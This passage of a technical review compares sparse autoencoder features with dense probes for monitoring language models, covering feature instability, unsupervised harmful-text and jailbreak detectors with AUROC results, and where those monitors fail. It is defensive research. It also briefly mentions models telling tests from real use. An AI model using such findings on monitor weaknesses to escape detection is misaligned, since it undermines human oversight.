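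This makes it unlikely that the large activations explain why SAE probes perform worse than dense ones. The Gemma 2 models in the main comparisons were also little affected, since 87% to 92% of their top features were already shared. The instability matters more for readability, because an operator who picks features by their importance to the model may end up describing features that arose by chance in one training run.

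Even after the repair, 44% to 68% of all features were shared, which means many features in a dictionary still depend on the seed. Delisle and Tan cite other work that partly addresses this concern by showing that the subspaces spanned by groups of features recur more reliably than the individual features. Two SAEs could therefore hold much the same information and support equally good classifiers while dividing that information into different named features.

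An SAE may also have no single feature for a concept. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for a feature in Gemma-3-1B that matched their probe direction for separating tests from ordinary use. No feature had a cosine above 0.20 in absolute value with that direction, so no single feature's direction accounted for more than 4% of its squared length. Most of the features that differed strongly between tests and ordinary use responded to formatting. The team calls this analysis exploratory, and it covers only one small model.

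A feature and a probe can give texts similar scores even when the cosine between their directions is low. If every activation had the form (t, t), the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give identical scores despite a cosine of zero. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a milder version of this effect is possible. Heindrich and colleagues also found only slight similarity between their dense probes and individual features, although the best features classified 80% of examples correctly. To find out whether a feature can replace a probe, one has to compare their scores on texts.

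### Learning only from harmless texts

Labelled harmful examples go out of date as attackers find new methods. A monitor can instead learn what harmless texts look like and flag anything unusual. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, argue that SAE features suit this approach because similar texts tend to activate the same small set of features.

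Their simpler detector works as follows:

1. Encode about 206,000 harmless examples with an SAE, using the last token of the model's response.
2. Group the examples into clusters and store the average feature strengths of each cluster, μ_c.
3. Build a mask m that keeps only the features that fire most often across all the harmless examples.
4. Score a new text, with feature strengths z, by its distance from the nearest cluster's average on those features:

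 S = Σⱼ mⱼ |zⱼ − μ_c,ⱼ|

A more elaborate version learns a mask and a small adjustment to the SAE for each cluster. It scores a text by how badly the adjusted SAE reconstructs the text's activation.

Chen and colleagues tested these detectors on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. The table gives averages over five models with at least eight billion parameters. The detection rates and the last row's AUROC come from averaging the published results for each model.

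| Detector | Input | AUROC | Harmful texts caught at an FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Raw activations | 0.692 | 38% |
| CVDD | SAE features | 0.806 | — |
| Mahalanobis distance | Raw activations | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | Raw activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Clusters with one shared mask | SAE features | 0.904 | 47% |
| Clusters with learned masks | SAE features | 0.909 | 62% |
| Linear probe trained on harmful examples | Raw activations | 0.986 | 94% |

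CVDD is an older method that measures a text's distance from cluster centres. Replacing its input with SAE features raised its AUROC by 0.114, but the SAE also replaced the embedding that CVDD would otherwise train, so the gain may not come entirely from the features.

Two standard detectors did much better than CVDD without any SAE. The Mahalanobis distance is

D(h)² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average harmless activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. It treats a deviation as unusual only if harmless texts rarely vary that way, the same correction that can improve a difference-of-means probe. The Gaussian mixture fits several such clouds of points instead of one. Its AUROC was within 0.006 of the best SAE detector's on average, and it led on two of the five models. SAE features therefore helped a simple distance measure a great deal, but added little to what a covariance estimate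 already achieves on raw activations.

The proposed explanation also doesn't account for one result. If each cluster has its own small set of relevant features, choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster should work well, but this gave an AUROC of only 0.790, compared with 0.904 for the shared mask.

Unfamiliar harmless texts are the main problem for this approach. The harmless training examples included the harmless parts of the test benchmarks, so most of the first test used familiar material. When Chen and colleagues added harmless texts from two new sources, the AUROC of the detector with the shared mask ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six models. On the models with an AUROC below 0.5, the detector typically scored a harmless text as more unusual than a harmful one.

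They found that harmful texts and new harmless texts tend to fall into different clusters, so they rescaled the scores within each cluster. They fitted the rescaling on 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data. The same detector then reached an AUROC of 0.962 to 0.986, and the version with learned masks reached 0.976 to 0.990. Both did better than a similarly calibrated Gaussian mixture on five of the six models.

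This is the best evidence in the study for using SAE features, but the calibrated detectors no longer learn from harmless texts alone. The new harmless examples used for calibration also came from the same two sources as the test texts, so an unfamiliar source could cause the same failure.

An operator without harmful examples can still pick an SAE feature by its description and set its threshold from harmless texts alone, or ask the language model directly whether a text is harmful. Tillman and Mossing found the second method to be a strong baseline when extra computation is available. The first method depends on the accuracy of the description, which can be badly wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, a feature with an AUROC of 0.989 for places in Italy was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

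### Finding shortcuts and bad labels

Readable features could justify using an SAE even if they don't improve accuracy, because they can reveal shortcuts in the training data, as the question-mark feature did for Smith and colleagues' harmful prompts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

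They then looked for the same shortcut without an SAE, by running the ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and reading the passages around its highest scores. Most of these scores were on punctuation, so this probe revealed the shortcut too.

SAE features also helped reveal incorrect labels. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Many of the sentences where this feature conflicted with the label were in fact ungrammatical. Here too, the team later found the same errors by checking where logistic regression predictions conflicted with the labels.

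The share of wrong labels was estimated by taking a majority vote of three language models on 1,000 sentences. The vote differed from 25% of the labels. An earlier check with human judges found 13% disagreement, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes by the language models.

On the sentences whose labels the vote rejected, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than a probe with 128 SAE features, which did considerably better than logistic regression. This is probably because a single feature has too few fitted parameters to learn the labelling errors. But all three were about equally accurate on the full set of corrected labels, so the single feature must have done worse on the sentences whose original labels were right. It is therefore more useful for finding suspicious labels than for replacing the classifier.

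A dense probe's top-scoring texts can therefore reveal much of what SAE features reveal, but they are less convenient. Someone has to run each new probe over a large collection of text and read the results, while public websites already hold descriptions and example texts for many SAE features. The top-scoring texts also mix everything the probe responds to, so the strongest pattern can hide weaker ones that a list of SAE features can show separately. In the ChatGPT case, reading more of the top-scoring texts would probably have turned up more punctuation.

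### Explaining a single alarm

An operator who reviews an alarm wants to know what in the text caused it. A dense probe's token scores show where the evidence is, and its weights show exactly how much each activation dimension contributed. These contributions are hard to interpret because the dimensions have no individual meaning.

Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe has the same problem. They broke down its score of 18.11 for a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb into contributions from pairs of columns, and two of the largest contributions were 0.005 each. The breakdown is exact, but a reviewer could learn little from it. They acknowledge that such combinations aren't obviously legible to people and suggest using SAE features instead of columns in future work.

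For a linear probe, this doesn't require a new monitor. An SAE splits an activation h into its reconstruction ĥ and a remainder, h − ĥ. With d₀ for the decoder's fixed vector, the probe's score on a token becomes

s = Σᵢ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·d₀ + w·(h − ĥ) + b

Each term of the sum is the exact contribution of one SAE feature to the dense probe's score. If the monitor averages raw token scores, each feature's contributions can be averaged in the same way. If it takes the maximum, the explanation applies to the highest-scoring token. The SAE has to run only on flagged texts, and the probe's accuracy stays the same.

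The small SAE from the previous section encoded the activation (3, 0.4) as the feature "right" at strength 2.5, with a remainder of (0.5, 0.4). A probe with weights (1, 1) and no constant scores this activation at 3.4, of which "right" contributes 2.5 and the remainder 0.9. A probe with weights (0, 1) scores it at 0.4, all of which comes from the remainder. In the second case, the reviewer can't use the SAE to explain the alarm, but can see this from the breakdown.
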